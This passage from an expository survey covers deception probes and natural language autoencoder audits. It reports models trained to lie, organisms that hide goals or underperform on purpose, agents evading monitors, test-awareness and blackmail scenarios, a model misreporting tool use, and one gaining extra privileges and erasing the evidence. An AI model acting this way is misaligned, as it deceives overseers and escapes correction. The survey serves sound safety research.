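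ROC-AUC for the truth = 1 − ROC-AUC for the prescribed answer.

A score near zero for the truth is therefore a score near one for the prescribed answer, and it doesn't show that the model's internal representations no longer encode the truth.

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game, rewarding it for true answers to allies and false answers to rivals. The model had to reply with a letter from a code that changed in every trial, so a probe couldn't succeed just by predicting the letter. After training, the model lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, a probe trained on ally trials had a ROC-AUC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. Probes trained on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same activations.

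The usual check on held-out honest answers would not reveal the problem. Jayabahu instructed Llama-3.1-8B to lie to rivals and trained two probes, both of which classified new ally trials perfectly. On the same rival trials, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. The only difference between them was that the first was trained with the system prompt used in the test and the second with another version of it.

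The comparison in Gemma does not isolate the effect of separating the labels, because the mixed probes were also trained on about twice as many examples. And since the prompt states the flag's value, a probe might just be reading a stored copy of it. In another version, Gemma had to work out the value by comparing the lengths of two queues. The mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, so it wasn't just reading a copied word. But no model lied reliably in this version of the game.

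The evidence that the models use this information is weak. Adding the mixed probe's direction to the activations turned at most 2 in 1,000 of the trained Gemma's answers to rivals into truthful ones. A stronger intervention in Qwen2.5-14B changed more answers, but it may have favoured one value regardless of which was true.

A similar ambiguity affects probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions. Where the dishonest instruction calls for a lie, the label "told to be dishonest" agrees with the label "lied" at a rate of

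½ × [(1 − lying rate under the honest instruction) + lying rate under the dishonest instruction],

provided that both instructions occur equally often. For Llama-3.1-8B the two lying rates were 11.8% and 68.8%, so the labels agreed in 78.5% of cases. Gemma-2-9B obeyed both instructions every time, so its labels agreed in every case. With data like Gemma's, no test can distinguish a lie detector from a detector of instructions.

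### A large collection of falsehoods

Jayabahu's remedy requires labelled examples of lies, which aren't available for a model that nobody has yet caught lying. *Telling FIBS* tries to solve this problem by training probes on contextual falsehoods, which are easy to label, and testing them on introspective ones. Its dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 conversations in 28 groups, half with a knowing falsehood in the final reply and half without.

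About three quarters of the conversations come from existing datasets, with an added question such as "Did you answer accurately?". Both the original answer and the reply to the question can be honest or deceptive. For example, if an assistant has lied and then says "No", its final reply is honest. With all four combinations, a probe can't succeed just by detecting an earlier lie. Most of the other conversations come from deception games, from instructions or pressure to lie, and from personas that behave badly. The researchers estimate that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong, although they used another AI model, Claude Fable 5, to check them.

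They trained four types of probe on activations from six layers. The simplest averages the results of separate linear probes, one for each layer. The second adds a hidden layer of 256 units to each of these probes. The third, called EFC, combines the layers' activations at each token, then uses the average of the combined activations across tokens and how they vary together. The fourth, called axial, is a small transformer that passes information across tokens and then across layers.

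To test an answer, the researchers often add the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and insert the replies "Yes" and "No" in turn. They then take the difference between the probe's two scores, which removes anything the conversation contributes equally to both. As a baseline without a probe, they compare the probabilities the model gives to "Yes" and "No".

One test used 90 politically sensitive questions to which models developed in China are known to give false answers. All four probes had a ROC-AUC of at least 0.98 in every model except the smallest of the six tested. However, another AI model had labelled the answers, and the researchers kept only those it rated clearly false or clearly truthful. The test therefore excluded ambiguous answers, which a detector used in practice would also have to judge.

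The hardest test used eight model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. Each had learned to pursue a hidden goal, such as inventing citations on AI safety, and to deny having it. The probes had to distinguish these false denials from true denials of goals the model did not have. Results for the axial probe were uneven:

| Model organisms | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Five of the eight | 0.904–0.997 |
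| The two gender organisms | 0.81 and 0.83 |
| The one that deliberately underperforms at mathematics | 0.63 |

In one comparison, two model organisms denied the same goal in conversations with the same structure, but only one was lying. The axial probe separated the two sets of conversations with a ROC-AUC of 0.995, which no method based only on the text could do.

The researchers argue that the mathematics organism may not believe it has the hidden goal when asked about it. After they added an example of its deliberate underperformance to the conversation, the ROC-AUC rose to 0.93. This fits their explanation, but the example may have made the question easier in some other way. Without independent evidence of the model's beliefs, the researchers could explain almost any missed lie as a denial the model thought was true.

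The probes were no better than the models' own probabilities in this test. Across the eight organisms, the median ROC-AUC was 0.908 for the axial probe and 0.913 for the baseline, which used the models' probabilities for "Yes" and "No" after the follow-up question. Although the models denied their goals, these probabilities revealed about as much as their activations did.

Probes had a clearer advantage with agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. In 14 simulated workplaces from the SHADE-Arena benchmark, some agents had instructions to pursue a hidden side task. The best probe detected steps towards it with a ROC-AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest AI monitor that read only the agents' actions. Across this benchmark and a second one, the EFC probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the relevant steps than an AI monitor, Kimi K3,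 at a false-alarm rate of 1%. These agents were following instructions to hide something, so the result doesn't show how well the probe would detect a plan that a model formed on its own.

### Role-play and other kinds of lies

Earlier probes often fail when a model takes on a role. Von Klinski and colleagues gave three models 15 roles whose beliefs contradict established facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from *1984*. They collected 8,916 responses, pairing the factual answer each model gave as an ordinary assistant with the false one it gave in a role. They then tested eight existing probes.

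In this form, the system prompt alone reveals which answers are false. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the role's prompt, so that a probe had to respond to the answer itself. In a separate compliance test, the wrong answer followed an instruction and the right one broke it. For example, a user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two answers are "(13)" and "[11]". These are the ROC-AUC values for five of the earlier probes and a new one on Llama 3.3 70B:

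| Training of the probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the role's prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Scenes with a reason to deceive (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
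| True and false replies to the same conversation | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe from von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The low scores in the last column suggest that the older probes partly detect whether an answer follows instructions. This resembles the confusion in Jayabahu's game. In ordinary training data, honest answers usually also follow instructions, so the labels can't separate honesty from obedience.

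Von Klinski and colleagues used a similar solution, adding questions for which the system prompt calls for the wrong answer to their new probe's training data. The probe's perfect score on the compliance test is therefore unsurprising. Its strong performance on the roles is better evidence, because it was not trained on them. Other confusions probably remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the compliance test and two similar tests, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the role's prompt.

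Probes can also fail to transfer between kinds of lies. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on general examples of honest and deceptive answers, including 1,000 from a dataset called DolusChat. They tested them on four kinds of lies told by Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The table compares their linear probe with one trained on examples of the same kind of lie, both at about two thirds of the model's depth:

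| Kind of lie | General probe | Probe trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something false about itself | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.13 | 0.95 |

For each kind of lie, the model's activations clearly differ between lies and honest answers, but the difference is not the same for every kind. Reversing the general probe would raise its score on the last kind to 0.87 and lower its score on the first to 0.16, so choosing the right version would require knowing which kind of lie to expect. More flexible probes did better only occasionally, and sparse autoencoder features did no better overall than the original activations.

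The last column is an optimistic upper limit. Its probes use activations from a follow-up question and were trained on labelled examples from the same test, so they may rely on cues specific to that test.

Neither study tested the FIBS probes, which were trained on far more varied data. Results on SHADE-Arena were still improving when the researchers used the whole FIBS training set, so too few examples could explain some of the earlier failures. But more data will only help probes distinguish truth from obedience if it includes enough cases where the two conflict.

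### The shortage of clear labels

To test a deception detector, researchers need cases they can confidently label as strategic deception or as honest. Smith and colleagues argue that not enough such cases exist, which is a problem whichever probe researchers choose.

A model that states a falsehood may be writing fiction rather than lying. In a scenario from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who must answer the President's questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it also described itself snapping to attention and keeping its face calm. It seems to have treated the prompt as a writing exercise. When the researchers asked it what job a person who writes such prompts was likely to have, it often suggested AI safety researcher. One group of conversations in FIBS starts from MASK, so the same doubt applies to some of the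 FIBS training data.

An instruction can also explain a model's false answer better than a wish to deceive does. In an early version of Moustafa and colleagues' test with hazardous questions, the user says that a correct answer will help to build a biological weapon and demands a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. A test that checked only the letter would label this response a lie, but it is a poor example of deception because it reveals that the letter is wrong.

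A prompt may change what a model believes. After a system prompt told Gemini that it was a different model, Qwen, it rarely said otherwise in response to ordinary questions. Under a MASK prompt, by contrast, it nearly always identified itself as Gemini once the researchers told it to stop role-playing. Smith and colleagues suggest that the system prompt had changed the model's belief about its identity, so "I am Qwen" might not be a lie. Telling the model to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect, which is some evidence against the alternative explanation that it was simply following its system prompt.

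Some researchers use a model's written reasoning to decide whether it meant to deceive. This works when the model states its intention, but they then count any deception without a stated intention as honest. *Telling FIBS* instead looks for statements that the model believes are false, which avoids having to establish intent. Researchers must still establish what the model believes, and Smith and colleagues expect a similar problem with model organisms.

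The eighth model organism in *Telling FIBS* was trained to have a hidden goal of steering paying business customers, but not free users, towards a fictional company called Bird Labs. The probe detected false denials of this goal with a ROC-AUC of 0.997 when the model was talking to business customers, but only 0.75 when it was talking to free users. The researchers suggest that the model adopts a different persona for free users, one that in some sense believes it has no hidden goal. If so, the model is not knowingly stating falsehoods to free users, and the probe should not flag those denials. But a safety audit carried out as a free user would miss the goal.

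A model that represents its false claim as justified may show no conflict for a probe to detect. This is an implication of the argument about harmful behaviour in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026).

### One lie in a thousand answers

For the Bird Labs organism talking to business customers, the probe had a recall of 94%, meaning that it flagged 94% of the lies, and it wrongly flagged 2% of the honest denials. Suppose a detector kept these rates in everyday use, and one answer in 1,000 was a lie. In 100,000 answers, there would be

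- 100 lies, of which it would flag 94, and
- 99,900 honest answers, of which it would flag 1,998.

Only 94 of the 2,092 alarms would be real, or about 4.5%. In general, with recall r, false-alarm rate f and a share p of lies,

share of alarms that are real = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p)).

For half the alarms to be real at the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.09%.

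Running a second detector on every flagged answer could help. If it had the same recall and false-alarm rate as the first, and its errors were independent of the first's, it would flag about 88 lies and 40 honest answers again, so 69% of the answers still flagged would be lies. But two probes that both fail to distinguish lying from disobedience would tend to make the same errors, so the second would help much less.

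False alarms become more likely when a probe scores every step an agent takes. If the false-alarm rate were 1% per step and errors were independent, an honest agent that took 50 steps would have about a 39% chance of triggering at least one.

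## Audits that read a production model's activations as text

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in March 2025, Lindsey and other Anthropic researchers reported how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model answered 95 and, when asked how, described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Its activations pointed to a different method, in which one group of features estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out that its last digit was 5, and the two together gave 95.

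The model's wrong explanation probably came from human texts, where it had learned how people explain addition. It was probably not a lie, since nothing suggests that the model had a true account of its own arithmetic to conceal. Either way, the explanation would have misled an auditor who asked the model about its method.

The researchers traced the sum with an attribution graph, which maps how a model arrived at an answer. The graph's points are features much like those of a sparse autoencoder, and its arrows estimate how strongly each feature affected later features and the output. The estimates come from gradients, which measure how much one number in a network changes after a tiny change in another. Each graph covers only one answer, and interpreting it takes a trained researcher. Anthropic has since developed a method that turns activations into English, and has used it to audit its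 models before release.

### From an activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built the method from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation h in place of a word's vector, inside a fixed prompt that asks for a description. It writes a few short passages. The second copy, the reconstructor, stops at the layer that h came from. It reads only the description and tries to reproduce h. Together they form a natural language autoencoder, or NLA, and training adjusts both to reduce

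loss = average of ‖h − reconstructed h‖².

The idea is that if the reconstructor can recover the activation from the text, the text must carry much of the activation's information. The researchers express the result as

variance explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − mean activation‖²).

Guessing the mean activation every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. If activations had an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and 0.15 from their reconstructions, the score would be 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

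A verbaliser that starts as a copy of the model writes nonsense, because the model has never received a late-layer activation in place of a word. For a warm start, the researchers therefore gave snippets of text to Claude Opus 4.5 and asked it to summarise the features a language model would use to predict what came next. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activation at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. After this stage, the NLAs typically explained 30 to 40% of the variance.

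Reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor converts each one back into an activation. Training then makes the descriptions with smaller reconstruction errors more likely, while a penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to its starting style. The reconstructor also learns from the new descriptions during this training.

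The loss doesn't reward descriptions for being true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the NLAs on five tasks where they could anticipate what the activation encoded. Scores improved during training for all three Claude models, although some gains were small. On one set of classification questions, the score of the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

An activation oracle also describes activations in words, but it answers a question that the researcher supplies. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples with known answers. Some examples were about the instructions a model had received, some were yes-or-no questions such as whether a review was positive, and others were about the words just before or after the activation. The researchers then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had fine-tuned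 to hint at a secret word without saying it. With one direct question, the oracles recovered the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model.

Asking an oracle a question lets the auditor target a specific concern, but the question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings changed their oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. An NLA receives no question, so if it reports that the model takes the user for a Russian speaker, the idea can't have come from the auditor. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) recommends oracles for complex, open-ended questions, such as why a model backtracked, but notes that they still have clear limits.

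### Tracing odd behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6

While auditing Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic's researchers noticed that the model sometimes ignored the results of its tools. In one test, a user asked it to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned 492.

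The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the problem and later relied on that result. They mentioned deception and awareness of an error only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive the user.

They checked the first part of this account with an attribution graph. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active across the original problem, and a feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's result. Both contributed to the answer, but the model's earlier calculation had more influence. The graph therefore supports the claim that the model used its own result. It doesn't test the claim about deception, which rests on where certain words appeared in the NLA's descriptions. The model's answer of 491 was correct, but the user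 had asked it to use the tool and could easily have assumed that the number came from there.

It is unclear how much the NLA contributed here. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues described the behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause. Both named the right cause as their first guess in all ten attempts. The people who wrote the description already knew the cause, which may have made it easier to guess. Even so, an auditor could probably have reached this hypothesis without reading any activations, but would still have needed the attribution graph to test it.

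A second case has better independent support. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such conversations, the NLA's descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual answer long before the model began to write, and rarely mentioned any other foreign language. In a conversation that ended in Russian, "Russian" appeared in the descriptions before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected that the cause was training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language, and they then found such data.

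NLAs also offer a way to test whether a model uses what they describe. The researchers edit a description, pass both versions through the reconstructor, and steer with the difference:

Δ = reconstruction of edited text − reconstruction of original text,

h becomes h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖.

In one experiment, a system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description of a single token and steered at that token. This produced odd answers more often than steering in a random direction did.

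The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so the steering seems to have changed something that came before the choice of answer. But the reconstructor might have produced a useful "penalty" direction from any text on the subject, so the result is weaker evidence that the verbaliser's full description was accurate. The behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

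### Unspoken suspicion of a test

Safety tests are informative only if a model behaves in them as it would in ordinary use. Researchers therefore look for evaluation awareness, which occurs when a model internally represents that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. To find awareness that the model didn't state, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's transcripts and used the NLA to describe their activations. A grading model then checked the descriptions for references to a test. The researchers counted a transcript as showing evaluation awareness if at least one of its 50 descriptions contained such a reference.

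By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never expressed suspicion in words. Among real coding sessions inside Anthropic with its tool Claude Code, the NLA flagged 2 of 50, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives some of the other rates:

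| Transcripts | Share with NLA-measured awareness |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems | 26% |
| A test for destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Claude Code sessions | 4% |
| Real conversations on claude.ai | Under 1% |

The rule of one description in 50 makes these percentages hard to interpret. If a share p of descriptions mentioned a test, and the mentions were independent, the share of transcripts flagged would be

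1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰.

A p of 0.6% would flag 26% of transcripts. The references probably cluster in certain transcripts, which would make the true p higher, but 26% doesn't mean that the model was 26% sure of being tested. The researchers say the same, and recommend the measure only for comparing one condition with another. The sample of 50 Claude Code sessions is also small. Two cases in 50 are compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 14%, so an evaluation with a rate just above 5% may not differ from ordinary use.

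Nobody can check these results against what the model believes. The researchers instead changed conditions that should make a test seem more or less likely, in three ways:

1. **Evaluations and real use.** Awareness was generally higher on evaluations than in real conversations.
2. **Steering.** They subtracted the activations for an ordinary prompt from those for a prompt which stated that the model was being tested. Adding the resulting vector raised NLA-measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered awareness on all six.
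3. **Realistic prompts.** They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several differences were within the range of chance.

These results agree with one another, but they all rely on a verbaliser that is itself a capable language model and may make inferences the original model never made. An activation might encode only "chemistry question with four options", and the verbaliser might add that this looks like a benchmark. Realistic wording would then lower the measured awareness even if the original model never encoded that it was being tested. The steering vector came from text about a test, so it might also lead the verbaliser to mention one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues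 acknowledge that the verbaliser could go beyond what an activation encodes, but they expect this to be limited because it receives one activation and not the whole conversation.

In the blackmail test, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair. Across the test's transcripts, suspicion of being tested appeared more often in the model's writing than in the NLA's descriptions. The blackmail test was also the only evaluation in which written suspicion exceeded 5%. In one transcript, though, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail Kyle and said nothing about a test, while the NLA's description included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

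Sampling explains some of this. If only 20 tokens in a 3,000-token response carried the suspicion, a random sample of 50 would miss all of them about 71% of the time. But even the descriptions from tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. An NLA can therefore miss a suspicion that the model has just written down, so a description that doesn't mention a test is weak evidence that the model doesn't suspect one.

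A simpler method would be to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer an NLA because the question might lead the model to notice clues it had previously missed, and because a deceptive model might not answer honestly. They accept that probes might also work. These measurements concern only whether Opus 4.6 suspected a test. Finding out whether it would have blackmailed Kyle without that suspicion would require changing the suspicion and observing what the model does.

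### A hidden motive in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Hidden motives are easier to study in a model organism, because its makers know which motives they trained into it. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Anthropic first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 such flaws, including a preference for recipes with chocolate, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and hide that it was doing so.

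Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the organism to an auditing agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, along with different sets of tools. To win, the agent had to discover that the organism knew its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models. Finding chocolate in every recipe wasn't enough. Anthropic's summary gives figures for audits without training data, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the rest:

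| What the agent could use | Result |
|---|---|
| No training data and no NLA | Won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools |
| No training data, with an NLA | Won 12% to 15% of the time |
| All the training data | An NLA raised the win rate, but a sparse autoencoder did not |
| Only the early training data, which included the invented study | Searching the data worked well, and an NLA added nothing |

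The agent did better with part of the training data than with all of it. With the full data, it mostly searched the later stages of training, where it seemed to expect the problem, and overlooked the invented study. The NLA also didn't help the agent find many more of the organism's habits. It mainly helped the agent connect a habit it had already seen with reward-model bias.

The agent's success rate rose substantially, from under 3% to as much as 15%, but it still failed at least 85% of the time. The scoring may also have favoured the NLA somewhat, because the researchers extended an earlier set of grading rules to give reports credit for evidence from inside the model. The old rules undervalued such evidence, so the researchers had good reason to extend them, but the change benefits tools that supply it.

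A more serious complication is that the researchers made the verbaliser from a copy of the organism, so it too had learned about the Oxford study. When its output mentioned the study, that information might have come from the activation or from the verbaliser's own training. Either could help an auditor, but only the first would show that the activation encoded the motive. Researchers could try to distinguish the two by giving the same verbaliser activations from an ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku and checking whether its output still mentioned reward models.

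The result also depended on the layer. The successful NLA read activations from just before the middle of the network. NLAs trained two thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not reward models, consistent with earlier work that found the relevant features only in the middle. An auditor who didn't already know where to look could easily have chosen the wrong layer. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) addressed this problem in Qwen3-8B, an open model, by giving the verbaliser activations from 28 layers at once. This made it better at finding secret words and concepts that appeared in earlier layers.

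### What reconstruction leaves unchecked

NLAs often invent details. For a passage about Korean history, Opus 4.6's NLA named a historical source that was on the right subject but that the passage didn't mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that this NLA's claims about the input text were accurate 64% of the time for themes, 28% for named people and things, and 24% for details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens, since recurring claims were more often true. These figures don't cover claims about what the model was thinking, which can't be checked against the text and could be more or less accurate.

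The reconstructor could in principle help to identify false claims, because reconstruction got worse when the researchers deleted true claims from descriptions than when they deleted false ones. But the difference was too noisy to judge a single claim, because a description only needs to distinguish one activation from another. If a verbaliser wrote "green" whenever an activation encoded a red light, and the reconstructor learned to treat "green" as red, the reconstruction would be perfect even though every description was false.

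Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make this argument in general terms. They say that reconstruction tests whether a text contains enough information to identify an activation, and that even a wrong description can pass this test. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a consistent result. In an experiment on 40 conversations, a monitor compared the true account of an activation with accounts of other activations, and it picked the true one in all 320 comparisons. When the alternatives were fluent versions of the true account with one, two or four false claims, it picked the true one only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%.

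Two studies of open models suggest how an NLA can score well with false text. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), Dingeto examined a released NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B. He changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative and measured

grounding of a claim = reconstruction score with the claim − score with the false alternative.

The descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of 1,517 claims made a noticeable difference. The reconstructions survived paraphrasing but collapsed when content words were masked, so they seem to depend more on a passage's general subject than on its details. The 2% is a lower limit because the test also missed information that the activations were known to encode.

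*How robust are natural language autoencoders* trained an NLA for the same Qwen model on deliberately false summaries. After reinforcement learning, it explained 0.68 of the variance, almost as much as the 0.70 of an NLA with an ordinary warm start, but 99.3% of its claims were implausible. In the ordinary NLA, reinforcement learning reduced the share of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6%. One likely reason the NLA trained on false summaries reconstructed so well is that even its false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word alone helps a great deal.

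This was a small model, trained with a fifth of the documents Anthropic used for its own version. The NLA for Opus 4.6 produced far more true claims, and its rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. But its variance explained was 0.61, lower than that of either small NLA, so higher variance explained doesn't mean that an NLA's claims are more likely to be true.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for hidden codes in the descriptions. They shuffled the descriptions, paraphrased them and translated them into French. Reconstruction suffered little, which rules out most codes based on exact wording. But translation turns a false "green" into a false "vert", so these tests would miss the code in the traffic-light example. Dingeto found codes of that kind in all five standard training runs on artificial data, where he knew the true content of each activation. He detected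 them with a second reconstructor that had not been trained with the verbaliser. True claims still improved its reconstructions, but most of the false wording that the first reconstructor had relied on did not.

Changes to the training may reduce the problem. Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for claims that another model judged true. Using it throughout training made the descriptions vague, but adding it only briefly at the end improved accuracy substantially. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, changed what the reconstructor predicts. A reconstructor that makes a single best guess can give the same reward to two descriptions that fit quite different ranges of activations. Their version models the whole range, and it slowed the growth of false claims in three families of open models.

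### Predicting what the model would do

Auditors usually want to know why a model did something. One way to test an explanation is to check whether it helps predict how the model would respond to a different prompt. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues collected thousands of surprising behaviours, mostly from real conversations, and used an AI agent to find their causes by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30.

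The researchers turned such results into claims that a particular edit would change a behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. Claude Opus 4.8 judged each claim, first from the conversation alone and then with the help of an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder.

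None of the three helped. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the NLA changed the ROC-AUC by −0.012 and each of the others by −0.005, and none of these differences was distinguishable from zero. Using different predictors or querying the tools more didn't change the result. The NLA's output usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour somewhere, but explicitly connected them for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit had worked. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) similarly found that reconstructing activations better doesn't necessarily mean reconstructing behaviour better.

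In these cases, though, the cause was in the prompt, which Opus 4.8 already had. A tool that reads activations is more useful when the cause isn't in the text, as with the Haiku organism. Karvonen and colleagues also make this point, but they consider the failure a bad sign for harder questions, such as whether a model behaved differently because it suspected a test without saying so, since nobody can settle those by editing a prompt.

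Bazzani and Mossing found that an NLA could recover some information missing from the model's answers. They asked Qwen3-8B about the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of an essay's writer. With almost all of their 32 phrasings, Qwen answered more accurately from the NLA's descriptions of its activations than from the original text. This is an output-representation gap like those that probes reveal, and as with probes, it is uncertain how much the trained reader contributed. Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen from the text alone, so there was less for an NLA to add.

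They also tested whether an NLA could identify why Qwen had chosen a wrong answer. In some cases a misleading mark beside the answer had caused the error, and in others Qwen gave the same wrong answer without the mark. Neither their improvements to the method nor training beyond the first 100 steps made the NLA better at distinguishing these cases. On some other tests, including one on the reasoning behind mathematical answers, performance rose early in training and then fell while reconstruction continued to improve.

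### Anthropic's audits of its own models

Outside researchers can't repeat the Opus 4.6 experiments, because only Anthropic can read that model's activations. The experiments also relied on Claude models at nearly every stage. One wrote the summaries for the warm start, others became the verbaliser and reconstructor, and others graded the results. If these models share a mistaken idea of what a test looks like, their agreement would hide the mistake. As a partial check, two of the researchers reviewed 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the awareness grader 97% of the time. This supports the grader's reading of the descriptions, but it can't show that the descriptions were right about Opus 4.6.

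Other evidence comes from outside Anthropic. Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related method at about the same time, and Anthropic released its training code along with NLAs for several open models. Dingeto's audit used one of those models, and the experiment with false summaries used the code. Both confirmed that NLAs can reconstruct activations well, but found the text less trustworthy than the reconstruction scores suggest. In *Would this change your answer?*, three Anthropic employees and a participant in the company's fellowship programme also reported unfavourable results.

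These audits can cover only part of a model's behaviour because an NLA writes up to about 500 tokens for each activation it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, so auditors must choose which parts to examine. The blackmail test showed how much a sample can miss. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging activations over many tokens before describing them. This helped detect invented facts, which leave traces across a whole passage, but made a secret word harder to find because the word appeared mostly at one position.

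Anthropic has nevertheless continued to use NLAs. According to Bazzani and Mossing, its researchers used them during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 to find cases in which the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned. Karvonen and colleagues report that the system card for Claude Mythos 5, which describes the model's safety testing, includes results from interpretability tools on similar questions, mostly with warnings about how far to trust the tools. An earlier case shows why such warnings are needed. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to give itself extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. The removal was visible in the model's actions, but the motive came from the NLA's description of the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection, and a motive can't be checked against the transcript as a quotation can.

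## Audits with matched applicants: equal decisions, unequal representations

An auditor can test whether a decision depends on an applicant's name, even though a transcript can't confirm the motive for the decision. The method is older than language models. In 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported answering job advertisements with invented CVs, some under names common among White Americans and some under names common among Black Americans, and comparing how often employers replied.

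In a matched-pair audit of a model, the auditor submits every application twice, changes only the name, and attributes any consistent difference in the decisions to the name. The two applications can be otherwise identical because the model processes each prompt separately, whereas an employer might notice the same CV arriving under two names. The auditor does not need access to the model's activations. The result applies only to the names and prompt tested.

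### Mortgage applications

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, compared a model's activations as well as its decisions. The paper is a preliminary draft, and although both work at the Bank of England, the views in it are their own. They created 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications using 15 typically Black and 15 typically White names. Both applications in a pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, county and ratio of loan to property value. The model had to answer with one letter, A to approve or B to deny.

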